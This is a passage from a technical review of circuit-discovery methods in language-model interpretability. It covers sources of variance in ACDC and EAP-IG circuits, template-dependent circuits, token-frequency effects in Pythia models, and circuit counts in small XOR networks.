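Most of the change for greater-than came from how the scores were combined. With summed scores and corrupted values, EAP-IG gave a circuit of 16 edges and an index of 0.571 (16/28), so all 16 edges were in the median circuit. Switching from mean ablation to corrupted values therefore only made the circuit smaller, while switching from the sum to the median replaced most of its edges. Extreme scores have little effect on a median, so an edge with a large effect on a few prompts can rank high by the sum and low by the median.

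The circuits may also have been too small to do the task. The five configurations that used corrupted values all had an error of 0.69 on IOI, although their circuits had between three and twelve edges. On greater-than, the same five all had an error of 0.20. Within each task, their KL divergences were also identical to two digits. The most likely explanation is that the selected edges hardly affected the output. If so, the low overlaps show how sensitive the selection is, but they don't show that several different circuits can do the task.

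The results for GPT-2 small look less chaotic. Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 IOI circuits while varying the data and the settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%) appeared in any circuit, and 94 of these appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The most frequent edge, from the second-to-last MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

They tested only EAP and its relatives, not ACDC. But the variation in exact scores comes from the model and the prompts, so it also affects greedy pruning, which can amplify it.

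### Three kinds of variance

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when they word the same task differently. Sample-wise variance is how much a single fixed circuit's match to the model varies from prompt to prompt.

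Wu and colleagues regard resampling variance as largely a fault of the scoring method, and they reduce it with a modified version of EAP-IG named CEAP. Their explanation of sample-wise variance is that the usual measure of faithfulness exaggerates some errors. For a single prompt, they define unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − Q_C / Q_M|,

where Q_M is the change in the full model's score between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and Q_C is the same change for the circuit. On one agreement prompt, U was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges but rose to around 80 for a larger circuit. A larger circuit should be at least as good, so a jump of this size is a warning about the measure.

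The cause is that unfaithfulness, U, is the size of the circuit's error divided by the model's score, Q_M. Suppose that on one prompt the circuit's edges contribute 4.0 to the score and all other edges contribute 0.4. Then Q_M is 4.4 and U is 0.09. On a second prompt, the circuit's edges contribute 0.30 and the others −0.28. Then Q_M is 0.02 and U is 14, although the error is smaller, at 0.28 instead of 0.4.

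Wu and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m on all three tasks. Prompts with a weak effect tended to have high unfaithfulness but a smaller gap between circuit and model when the gap was measured without the division. They also found that the most important edges weaken more than the others when the overall effect is weak, so the edges outside the circuit account for a larger share of the remaining effect. Weak effects probably explain many of the extreme percentages that Miller and colleagues found for single IOI prompts, but not every bad score, since a circuit can also fail on a prompt where the model's effect is strong.

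### Different templates, different circuits

Variance from rephrasing the prompts is harder to dismiss. Researchers usually generate prompts from templates, which are sentences with gaps for the words that vary. For IOI, Wang and colleagues filled the gaps from a list of 100 first names and hand-made lists of 20 places and objects. A large dataset may therefore contain thousands of prompts but only a few sentence patterns.

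Wu and colleagues tested whether these patterns matter by extracting a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. They chose a circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness was below 0.2 and compared every pair of circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The circuits also depended on the template for the other two tasks and in Pythia-160m.

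Sampling noise can't easily produce this result, because noise in the scores would reduce the overlap within groups as well as between them, and it would not sort the prompts by template. The templates do differ in ways that a model might treat as different problems. They all involve agreement, but whether the verb is singular or plural depends on the first noun in some, as in "The book from the shelves", and on the second in others, as in "The authors that the book".

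If templates use different circuits, averaging over them can give a misleading result. Suppose that ten edges score 1 on template A and 0 on template B, ten others do the reverse, and ten more score 0.5 on both. In a dataset with 60% A prompts, the three groups average 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. A circuit of 20 edges then leaves out all the edges specific to B, so it may fail on the B prompts, which are 40% of the dataset. With 60% B prompts, it leaves out the edges specific to A instead. The circuit therefore depends on the researcher's mix of templates, and drawing more prompts in the same proportions only makes the method return the same misleading circuit more consistently.

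Wu and colleagues argue that because people can express a task in an unlimited number of ways, a complete circuit for it may be unattainable, and changing a known circuit may have unexpected effects on new wordings. In one example, they took a circuit that was supposed to encourage plural verbs from one prompt and patched it into another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. However, their agreement templates formed only two clearly separate groups, so a few circuits might cover most ordinary sentences, however many wordings are possible.

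They also asked whether a simpler network would use one circuit for all templates. They tested code-completion models that Gao and colleagues had trained in 2025 with most weights set to zero. Different templates still gave different circuits, though these overlapped more in the sparser models. The overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the models may have reused the same few components for everything instead of merging their methods for one task.

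### A circuit for every prompt

Franco and colleagues reached a similar result by a different route in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method, ACC++, traces why each attention head attends where it does. It needs only one run of the model on one prompt, with no corrupted partner and no average over a dataset:

1. Start from the heads that directly affect the score of the right answer, and note which token each head attends to.
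2. Split the head's input into the outputs of earlier components, and split each output into the separate directions that the head uses to compare tokens.
3. Rank these pieces by their estimated effect on the head's attention, and remove them from the top of the list until the attention falls below a threshold.
4. Record the removed pieces, named signals, as edges of the circuit, and repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote them.

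Step 3 is greedy, but it handles duplicates differently than ACDC does. If either of two signals alone can maintain a head's attention, removing one has little effect, so the algorithm then removes the other and records both. An arbitrary choice between duplicates is therefore less likely to explain why two of these circuits differ. The choice can still be arbitrary when a head needs both signals, because removing either one ends the search.

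Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to IOI prompts with 15 wordings, each in two versions, one with the right name first ("Mary and John … John gave") and one with it second ("John and Mary … John gave"). They then grouped the circuits by Jaccard similarity. GPT-2 small's circuits, which had 154 edges on average, fell into two families according to the order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference within either family. Pythia-160m's circuits formed many smaller families that followed the wording. Both models received prompts from the same collection, so the prompts alone can't explain why the families differ.

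In GPT-2, head 9 in layer 9, one of the name mover heads, copies the right name in both families, but the signals it receives point in directions more than 90 degrees apart. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, that mark would pick out the wrong name, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Comparing heads alone would miss this difference, because the same head copies the name in both cases.

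A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In an automated test, 63% of GPT-2's signals fitted their descriptions better than random text did. ACC++ also doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to write a signal, so its circuits leave out part of the computation. But *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also reports subtle differences between the two name orders in GPT-2 small. That study used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into a larger set of more interpretable features. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement makes it less likely that either one produced the difference.

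The families persist across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, Franco and colleagues compared circuits for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and distance in the languages' family tree. This correlation is uncertain because four languages make only six pairs.

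### Consistency across subtasks

If a model switches circuits between versions of a task, it may not have learned a general method. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, bases a measure on this idea. A stable model, in Sun's sense, uses the same circuit across the subtasks of a task, so "stability" here describes the model rather than the discovery method.

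Sun avoids choosing a cutoff by keeping a score for every edge,

c(e) = E[L(model without e) − L(model)],

where L measures performance. Sun calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the edges by score in each and calculates Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. A model is ε-stable if the average ρ between subtasks exceeds ε for every way of dividing the task under consideration.

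Sun first tested Gemma-2-2b on additions of numbers with one to eight digits, treating each of the 64 combinations of lengths as a subtask. When Sun linked subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed about five families. One family contained sums of two numbers of the same length, while sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number belonged to separate families. A model that used the rule a + b = b + a would not need to treat the last two differently. Gemma's accuracy also depended on the order of the numbers, by more than 20% in some cases.

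The second test compared how the model phi-1.5 handles logical expressions with and without parentheses. Parentheses never change the value of an expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False". Even so, phi-1.5 used significantly different soft circuits when they were added, and its accuracy fell by 40%. Parentheses can change the value of expressions that also contain "and" or "or". The soft circuits differed there too, but accuracy stayed about the same.

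Inconsistent circuits therefore accompanied failure in one case but not in the other. Sun accepts this and argues that stability is desirable only across subtasks that should be solved by the same method. That limits the claim that stability predicts generalisation, because a researcher must already know which subtasks those are. On a less well-understood task, an unstable circuit could mean either that the model hasn't learned the right method or that it is correctly using different methods for different subtasks.

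In Sun's third test, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b judged whether statements about sport were true or false. Asking the models to reason in writing first raised both their accuracy and the correlation between soft circuits. But Sun had divided the statements at random, and notes that the comparison therefore measures the variance of the estimate rather than consistency across real subtasks. The higher correlation may mean only that written reasoning makes the scores less noisy.

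Spearman's ρ also gives every edge the same weight, so a low correlation may come mostly from edges that hardly matter. Gemma-2-2b's graph has over 79,000 edges. If two subtasks ranked the top 200 identically and the rest at random, ρ would be about 0.01. Noise among the unimportant edges would not by itself sort the additions into families by length, so the families are stronger evidence of a real difference than the size of any one correlation.

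### Separating noise from real differences

Using more prompts reduces sampling noise but not a real difference between two conditions. To tell the two apart, a researcher can extract several circuits from each condition and compare the overlap within conditions with the overlap between them. Shuffling the circuits' condition labels many times shows how large a gap chance would produce. The gap is well above that level for the agreement templates and for the two name orders in GPT-2.

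Passing this test shows that the difference is systematic, but the model may still do the same thing in both conditions. Take the earlier network with output min(1, a + b), where head A always wrote 1, head B wrote 0.9 on a few weak prompts and 1 on the rest, and the threshold was 0.01. Suppose that 8% of one template's prompts are weak and 12% of another's. With enough prompts, ACDC will always keep B's edge for the first template and A's for the second. The Jaccard index is then 1 within each template and 0 between them, although the network computes the same function throughout and both heads are active on every prompt.

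When the circuits are exchanged, B's circuit loses an average of only 0.012 on the second template and A's loses nothing on the first, so either circuit explains both templates. If the model used different computations for the two templates, each circuit should do clearly worse on the other template than the circuit extracted from that template. Wu and colleagues' example with plural verbs is a failure of this kind, but it is a single case.

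Another test would be to run GPT-2 on one name order while giving head 9 in layer 9 the signals it receives under the other. If the head then attended to the wrong name, the signals would not be interchangeable, and the two families of circuits would reflect a difference in how the model finds the name.

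## Does token frequency change the mechanism or only the recovered circuit?

Prompts with different wording may pose different problems to a model, as the two name orders in IOI seem to do for GPT-2 small. When they do, it is hard to tell whether two circuits differ because the model computes something different or because the pruning method selected a different circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided this complication by keeping the task and prompt layout fixed and changing only how common the words were. ACDC returned measurably different circuits for rare and common words, but the researchers found no reliable evidence in the circuits' behaviour that the model copies the two kinds of word differently. They call this mismatch phantom specialisation.

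### Changing only how common the words are

Literal sequence copying is suitable for testing the effect of token frequency. The model sees five words and a target, and has to supply the target when the five words appear again. The meaning of the words is irrelevant, so their frequency can change without changing the task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the Pile, the collection of about 300 billion tokens on which the Pythia models were trained. They formed four bands, each covering a 3.5-fold range of frequencies, and a control condition that draws words from all four in proportion to their frequency. In the four band conditions, the words in a prompt and the random words in its corrupted partner all come from the same band. The table shows the conditions and the results for the largest model, Pythia-1.4b.

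| Condition | Occurrences per million tokens | Full model's accuracy | Average edges per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3–4.5 | 95.9% | 2,567 |
| Medium | 4.5–15 | 97.0% | 2,485 |
| High | 15–54 | 99.0% | 2,155 |
| Very high | 54–186 | 99.4% | 2,024 |
| Control | Mixed | 98.4% | 2,153 |

Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised, and either property might have affected the circuits. The researchers therefore used only lowercase words that form a single token, and gave every band the same mix of word lengths. This left 703 words per band. A fifth, even rarer band had only 97 suitable words, so they analysed it separately. Matching can't remove every difference between rare and common words, such as the contexts in which they usually appear.

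Five models, five conditions and three draws gave 75 circuits. For each model, the threshold τ came from the control condition and stayed the same for the other four, so differences in circuit size between bands don't reflect different thresholds. Each draw had 1,050 prompts for finding the circuit, but the software used only one batch, which held 256 prompts for the two smallest models, 128 for Pythia-410m, 96 for Pythia-1b and 64 for Pythia-1.4b. Measured effects are about twice as noisy with 64 prompts as with 256, so circuits from the larger models might vary more even if those models were no more redundant. Some variation also came from the computation itself, since ACDC could return slightly different edges on the same prompts with the same random seed.

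The models with at least 160 million parameters copied correctly on at least 92.9% of prompts in every band. Pythia-70m did so on only 30% of prompts in the low band and 67% in the very high band, which makes its circuits harder to interpret. Each of the 75 circuits outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases, and to one correct prompt out of 225 in the other six.

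### The signs of specialisation

In all five models, circuits from the same band shared more edges than circuits from different bands.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 (0.023–0.042) |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 (0.024–0.041) |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 (0.010–0.022) |
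| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 (0.003–0.023) |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 (0.008–0.030) |

None of the intervals includes zero, so word frequency influences which edges ACDC keeps, but the effect is small. Two circuits from the same band share only 8 to 55 more edges than two from different bands, and each circuit has between about 400 and 3,600 edges. Most of the disagreement occurs even between circuits from the same band. In Pythia-1.4b, new prompts from the same band lower the index from 1 to 0.385, and changing the band lowers it only a little further, to 0.366.

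In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger. None of these size differences was significant after correction for multiple tests, but with three circuits per band, such a test has little power. In Pythia-1.4b, low-band circuits had on average 543 more edges than very-high-band circuits, a difference more than six times the standard deviation within either band.

The strongest sign of specialisation came from testing circuits on other frequency bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues grouped the low and medium bands as rarer words and the high and very high bands as common words. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Part of this gap arises because rarer words are harder for any circuit. The table therefore uses the study's figures to compare both groups on the same test words,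 with each circuit's accuracy on its own band as the baseline.

| Model | Common words: their own circuits | Common words: rarer-word circuits | Rarer words: their own circuits | Rarer words: common-word circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 48.3% | 43.1% | 29.6% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 93.7% | 91.8% | 90.1% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1b | 93.6% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 83.4% |
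| Pythia-1.4b | 90.7% | 92.1% | 82.9% | 71.7% |

On common words, the choice of circuit changes the score by at most two points in the four larger models. On rarer words, circuits recovered from common words score 4 to 11 points lower than circuits recovered from the rarer words. Averaging over all frequency bands hides most of this loss. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits score only 2.3 points higher on their own condition than on the others, because small gains in the other direction partly offset the loss.

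The researchers attribute the asymmetry to circuit size. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from rarer words have about a fifth more edges, and a larger circuit usually works better on any input. This explanation doesn't require a separate mechanism for rare words, but it doesn't explain why their circuits are larger at the same threshold. The model may copy all words in the same way but need more supporting edges when the word is rare. If so, the circuits are not fully interchangeable, because a common-word circuit lacks some edges that rarer words need. Comparing circuits of equal size from the two groups would show whether performance depends on which edges a circuit contains or only on how many.

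### Most of the differing edges don't recur

An edge used only for rare words should appear in most circuits recovered from rare words and in few others. To look for such edges, Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions each edge was selected in. They call an edge band-specific if it was selected in only one condition, and universal if it was selected in all five.

Only about 1% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three draws of their condition, and 87% to 93% appeared in just one. Among universal edges, 57% to 82% appeared in all three. The pattern for band-specific edges is close to what random selection would produce. If ACDC had a 10% chance of selecting each edge in any run, whatever the words, then of the edges selected at least once in three runs, 90% would appear once, 10% twice and 0.4% three times. The measured shares in Pythia-1.4b were 90%, 10%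 and 1%.

The universal edges include much of the known mechanism for copying. Some heads record at each position which word came before it. Other heads, called induction heads, attend to the position whose preceding word matches the current one and copy the word there. In the copying task, that position comes right after the first occurrence of the last repeated word, and it holds the target. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads with this attention pattern belong to the universal core. The core contains the necessary heads but lacks many of the edges the circuit needs, so its accuracy alone is only 12.4%, compared with 87.9% for the full circuits.

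Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions is therefore too strict. The majority core, the set of edges found in at least three conditions, performs far better. In the models above 70 million parameters, it recovers at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit. Its accuracy for Pythia-1.4b is about 87%. Adding the edges found in only one or two conditions to the majority core therefore raises accuracy by less than one percentage point.

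The majority cores also overlap more than the full circuits do. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges that each condition contributes to the majority core have an average Jaccard index of 0.656 between conditions, against 0.366 for the full circuits. Selecting edges that most conditions share raises the overlap by construction, but it doesn't guarantee that those edges will work. The majority core's accuracy is therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap is.

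### How band-specific edges could seem to add 76 points

One reported result appears to conflict with the finding that band-specific edges contribute very little. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added these edges to the universal core of Pythia-1.4b to measure transfer efficiency, accuracy rose by almost 76 percentage points. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the same condition.

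But that test probably added every circuit edge outside the universal core, not only the band-specific ones. If so, both results can be right, because most of the gain would come from edges that several conditions share.

If so, the test compares whole circuits on their own condition and on other conditions, because the universal core plus all the other edges of a circuit is the full circuit. The accuracy of the full circuits supports this interpretation. In Pythia-1.4b, they score about 88% on their own condition and 86% on the others, and this difference matches the difference between the two gains. The same holds in the other four models. The 81% to 97% figure therefore describes how well whole circuits transfer. The case that band-specific edges are unimportant depends instead on their failure to recur and on how well the majority core works without them.

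Circuits in the test still did slightly better on their own condition than on the others. This same-band advantage ranged from 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy and was statistically significant in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation because it disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models with too little accuracy for an advantage of 0.02 to show up, and in Pythia-70m the added edges hurt performance. Only Pythia-160m allows a useful comparison, and its gain was 0.127 on both the same condition and the others.

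Mean ablation doesn't support their explanation either. In the three largest models, the same-band advantage was between 0.048 and 0.069, larger than under resample ablation, but it was not statistically significant, so the increase may be noise. A small same-band advantage could still be real, but none of these results suggests that the model uses a separate mechanism for each band.

### Why marginal edges change from run to run

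If small differences between samples tip ACDC's decisions, the edges that change should be those with effects close to the threshold. The software kept no record of how close each decision was, only of which edges ACDC retained. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore ranked all the edges by their EAP-IG scores and divided each edge's rank by the size of the ACDC circuit:

ρ = (rank of the edge by EAP-IG score) / (number of edges in the circuit).

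EAP-IG would also select the edge for a circuit of the same size if the value is below 1, and would leave it out if the value is above 1.

| Model | Median ρ, universal edges | Median ρ, band-specific edges | Band-specific edges with ρ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.44 | 1.11 | 59% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.47 | 1.70 | 73% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.50 | 2.29 | 78% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.42 | 1.95 | 76% |
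| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 3.25 | 84% |

A typical Pythia-1.4b circuit has about 2,280 edges. When another method ranks more than 80,000 edges by importance, the median universal edge is around 890th and the median band-specific edge around 7,400th. In every model, the median band-specific edge ranked as less important than the median universal edge in all 15 combinations of condition and draw. ACDC's selection therefore varies mostly among edges that the other method also ranks as less important.

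An edge with a low EAP-IG score can still matter, because the method divides credit among edges that do the same job. Such an edge may become essential once ACDC has removed its duplicates. The majority core's accuracy helps distinguish these edges from weak ones. Suppose that several edges are interchangeable and each of the five conditions keeps one at random. With two such edges, one must appear in at least three conditions, so the majority core always contains it. With three, there is a 37% chance that none appears in three or more conditions, and with five, the chance is 71%. If the task depended on many choices among three or more duplicates, the majority core would often lack an edge it needed. It recovers nearly all the accuracy, so such choices are probably uncommon, and most of the edges that change are probably either one of a pair or weak.

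Bayat Makou and colleagues compare these edges to spandrels, a term that the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture for features that arise as by-products of a structure and serve no purpose of their own. The comparison suits weak edges better than paired ones. If two edges do the same job, ACDC's choice between them is arbitrary, but the edge it keeps still serves a function in the circuit.

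### Swapping the model's internal state

Circuits could transfer well even if the model represented rare and common words differently. To test for such a difference more directly, Bayat Makou and colleagues worked with the full models instead of circuits. They ran one prompt with rare words and one with common words, and copied the residual stream at the final token from the rare-word run into the common-word run. Interchange accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model then gives the rare-word prompt's target.

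They tried the swap at every layer and used the layer where it worked best. In the four larger models, interchange accuracy was at least 0.94 for every pair of bands. Swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band, with a difference of at most 0.004. Swaps in the first three layers never transferred the answer, so the method distinguishes layers that contain the target at the final token from layers that don't.

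The choice of layer makes this result much less informative than it seems. In Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, the best layer was the last one. After that layer, the model only converts the residual stream at the final token into logits, so replacing the stream there must produce the first prompt's answer, however the model computed it. High interchange accuracy is therefore guaranteed if the full model can do the task. In Pythia-1b and Pythia-1.4b, only two layers remained after the swap. The results show that the last few layers can read an answer from any band, but they provide little evidence about how earlier layers computed it. Swapping the residual stream at middle layers, or the signals that induction heads use to find the target, would better test whether the mechanism is the same.

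### Can the tests detect two mechanisms?

A finding of no specialisation is only useful if the tests would have detected specialisation had it been present. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this with their small transformers, which either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. The first token of each prompt indicates which rule applies, so two prompts that differ only in that token can have different correct answers.

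The researchers trained ten models, each with four layers and four heads per layer. Seven learned both rules. The researchers checked whether the two rules used different parts of the network. In six of the seven, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite. The comparison included only these six models.

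ACDC and the transfer tests separated the two rules in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule also worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts, but each circuit had an accuracy of 57.7% on the other rule, where guessing between the two answers would score 50%. Edges specific to one rule slightly reduced accuracy on the other, which is why the transfer efficiency was negative.

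The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use largely separate components. The researchers selected the models for this separation, so the difference was about as easy to find as possible. A pretrained model might use the same heads for rare and common words but rely on some of them more for rare words, and the control doesn't show whether the tests would detect that. For the Pythia circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that their test would have an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They note that this estimate treats the 15 comparisons in each model as independent, although groups of them share circuits and draws.

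### Subject-verb agreement

The researchers repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold". They corrupted each prompt by switching the first noun between singular and plural. Only three bands had enough nouns of matching length, so the table covers those three, with 117 singular-plural pairs in each.

| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Transfer efficiency | Same-band advantage |
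|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.940 | 0.018 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.992 | 0.002 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.942 | 0.019 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.961 | 0.008 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.982 | 0.011 |

Circuits again differed in their edges but worked well on frequency bands other than the one they were recovered from. Changing the band had little consistent effect on edge overlap, and in Pythia-410m, circuits from different bands shared more edges than circuits from the same band.

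Pythia-410m was also the only model whose same-band advantage remained significant after a correction for testing five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the advantage by rearranging the band labels of the three circuits within each draw in every possible way. Three circuits have six orders, so three draws give 6³ = 216 labellings. The true labels gave a larger advantage than any other labelling, the strongest result this test can produce. The advantage fell to 0.002 under zero ablation, but the circuits were also much less accurate, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between zero and resample ablation. The researchers therefore don't claim that resample ablation created the advantage on this task. They do make that claim for the copying task, where the same caution applies.

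Two other findings from the copying task did not carry over. Circuits from rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in Pythia-160m they were smaller, with 92 edges for the low-frequency band and 109 for the high-frequency band. The asymmetry in transfer also reversed in four of the five models. These results fit the paper's explanation that larger circuits caused the asymmetry in copying, and they suggest that rare words don't generally need larger circuits.

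The majority cores again matched the full circuits, averaging between 99.6% and 103.8% of the circuits' accuracy. This is less impressive than on the copying task because the cores here are nearly as large as the circuits, so they should be about as accurate. Depending on the model, the majority cores contain 28 to 367 edges and the circuits average 30 to 386.

Smaller samples can't fully explain why copying circuits from the larger models vary more. On the agreement task, ACDC used 128 prompts for every model, but circuits from the same band still overlapped much less in Pythia-1.4b than in Pythia-70m.

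### Rare words take more layers

In the full models, token frequency changes the point in the network at which the early prediction settles on the final one. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to the residual stream after an earlier layer. This shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

The prediction settled 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for low-frequency words, depending on the model, and 61% to 72% of the way through for high-frequency words. The delay grew from less than half a layer in Pythia-70m to seven of the 24 layers in Pythia-1.4b. The logit lens can mislead because earlier layers may store information in a form that the model's final conversion to a prediction doesn't read well, so the researchers repeated the measurement with a version that learns a correction for each layer.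 The delay remained in all five models, although in Pythia-1.4b it shrank from 28% to 21% of the network's depth.

The cause of the delay is unknown. The later MLP blocks contribute slightly more to the answer when the word is rare, which may explain part of the delay. The same heads could also produce a weaker signal for rare words that takes more layers to outweigh the alternatives, so the delay doesn't require a second mechanism. The delay would also be consistent with the larger circuits for rare words in Pythia-1.4b, if the additional layers need additional edges. But the agreement task shows no sign of larger circuits for rare words, and nobody has tested whether the extra edges in the copying circuits cause the later predictions.

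### Three sources of variation

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why ACDC might return different circuits:

- *Extraction instability.* The method returns different edges when it runs again on the same kind of input.
- *Non-uniqueness.* More than one small set of edges can reproduce the behaviour, so different inputs can lead to different but equivalent circuits.
- *Degeneracy in the model.* The network itself contains several independent pathways that can each do the task.

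The draws provide direct evidence of instability. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. On each other's test prompts, these circuits still had 99.0% to 101.7% of the original accuracy, averaged by model. The results are also good evidence of non-uniqueness. If the method merely added useless edges at random, the shared edges would work by themselves, but the universal core of Pythia-1.4b does not.

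However, the circuits are interchangeable only on average, not on individual prompts. Chance-corrected agreement on which prompts they got right was near zero between circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 between circuits from different bands.

Evidence for degeneracy in the model is weaker. The researchers say that their results are consistent with it but would look the same if the network had one pathway with some optional edges. They suggest ablating several circuits to distinguish the two. The ablations of single circuits already count against the network having two complete and separate pathways for copying. If ACDC had kept one of these, removing that circuit would have left the other intact, but accuracy fell to zero or almost zero in all 75 cases. Any redundancy is therefore more likely to consist of alternative connections within a shared mechanism.

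### Differences inside an edge or a component

The circuit evidence comes from one family of models and mostly from one discovery method. Circuits found with EAP-IG also showed no consistent same-band advantage, but they needed many more edges to work. Three draws per condition is also a small sample. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, because their comparison of overlaps in Pythia-1b had only a 69% chance of detecting a gap of the size they found. The 75 copying circuits alone took about 736 GPU-hours.

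An edge-level circuit can't represent some differences, so more draws would not reveal them. ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together. If the model used an edge at one position for rare words and at another for common words, both circuits would include the edge, and it would still work after a transfer. To look for such cases, the researchers calculated EAP-IG scores separately at each of the five repeated words. For edges shared by two circuits, they compared how the scores were distributed over these positions, using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. The average similarity was 0.981 to 0.995 for circuits from the same band and 0.978 to 0.990 for circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically reliable in every model but very small, and it doesn't show whether the positions matter for accuracy. Pruning edges separately at each position would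 test this directly.

The same edge can also carry different signals, as Franco and colleagues found for the name mover head in GPT-2 small. In their case the components were the same but the computation appeared to differ, whereas the Pythia circuits had different edges but appeared to compute the same thing. Edge overlap can therefore overstate or understate how similar two circuits' computations are. Franco and colleagues changed the order of the names in their prompts, which can change how a model has to find the answer, while the frequency experiment kept the order of the prompt's parts fixed. This may be why only Franco and colleagues found a clear difference in computation.

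Some specialisation for rare words may also exist inside the MLP blocks. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Liu and colleagues found that Pythia and GPT-2 process rare tokens with coordinated groups of neurons scattered through the shared MLP layers. In the graphs that ACDC prunes, each MLP block is a single node, so a circuit could have the same edges for rare and common words even if different neurons process them.

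## How many different circuits can support one task?

The 75 copying circuits from the Pythia models are only a sample of the circuits that would work. In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit and count the ones that do the task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for a network with 18 connections and found 85 working circuits. Language models are far too large for such a count, so Chen, Jin and colleagues trained a discovery method to find working circuits that share as few edges as possible.

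### Every circuit in a tiny network

The network with 18 connections computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. Its connections form 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible subsets. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with everything outside it removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on every test input.

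Some of the 85 may be minor variants of each other, because a circuit didn't have to be minimal. If a researcher can add five connections to a working circuit in any combination without causing an error, that circuit and its variants make up 2⁵ = 32 of the entries.

They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate by choosing a cutoff above which its activation counts as 1. The label can depend on the cutoff. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2, so it is an OR gate with a cutoff of 0.5 and an AND gate with a cutoff of 1.5. Both labels are valid if the rest of the circuit is consistent with both. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Such totals don't require many fundamentally different algorithms, because the numbers of possible labels at different neurons multiply. Five neurons with three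 possible labels each give 3⁵ = 243 interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when values from one input replace those from another. Two formulas fitted the first network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. In another network of the same size, four of 56 formulas fitted. But two of those four use the same pair of neurons to represent "both inputs are 1" and "at least one input is 1", and differ only in whether a high activation means yes or no, so the number of formulas also overstates the number of different mechanisms.

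As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the count covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but there was no significant change beyond four gates. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so they might have fewer interpretations for each task than their size suggests, but six gates are too few to establish this.

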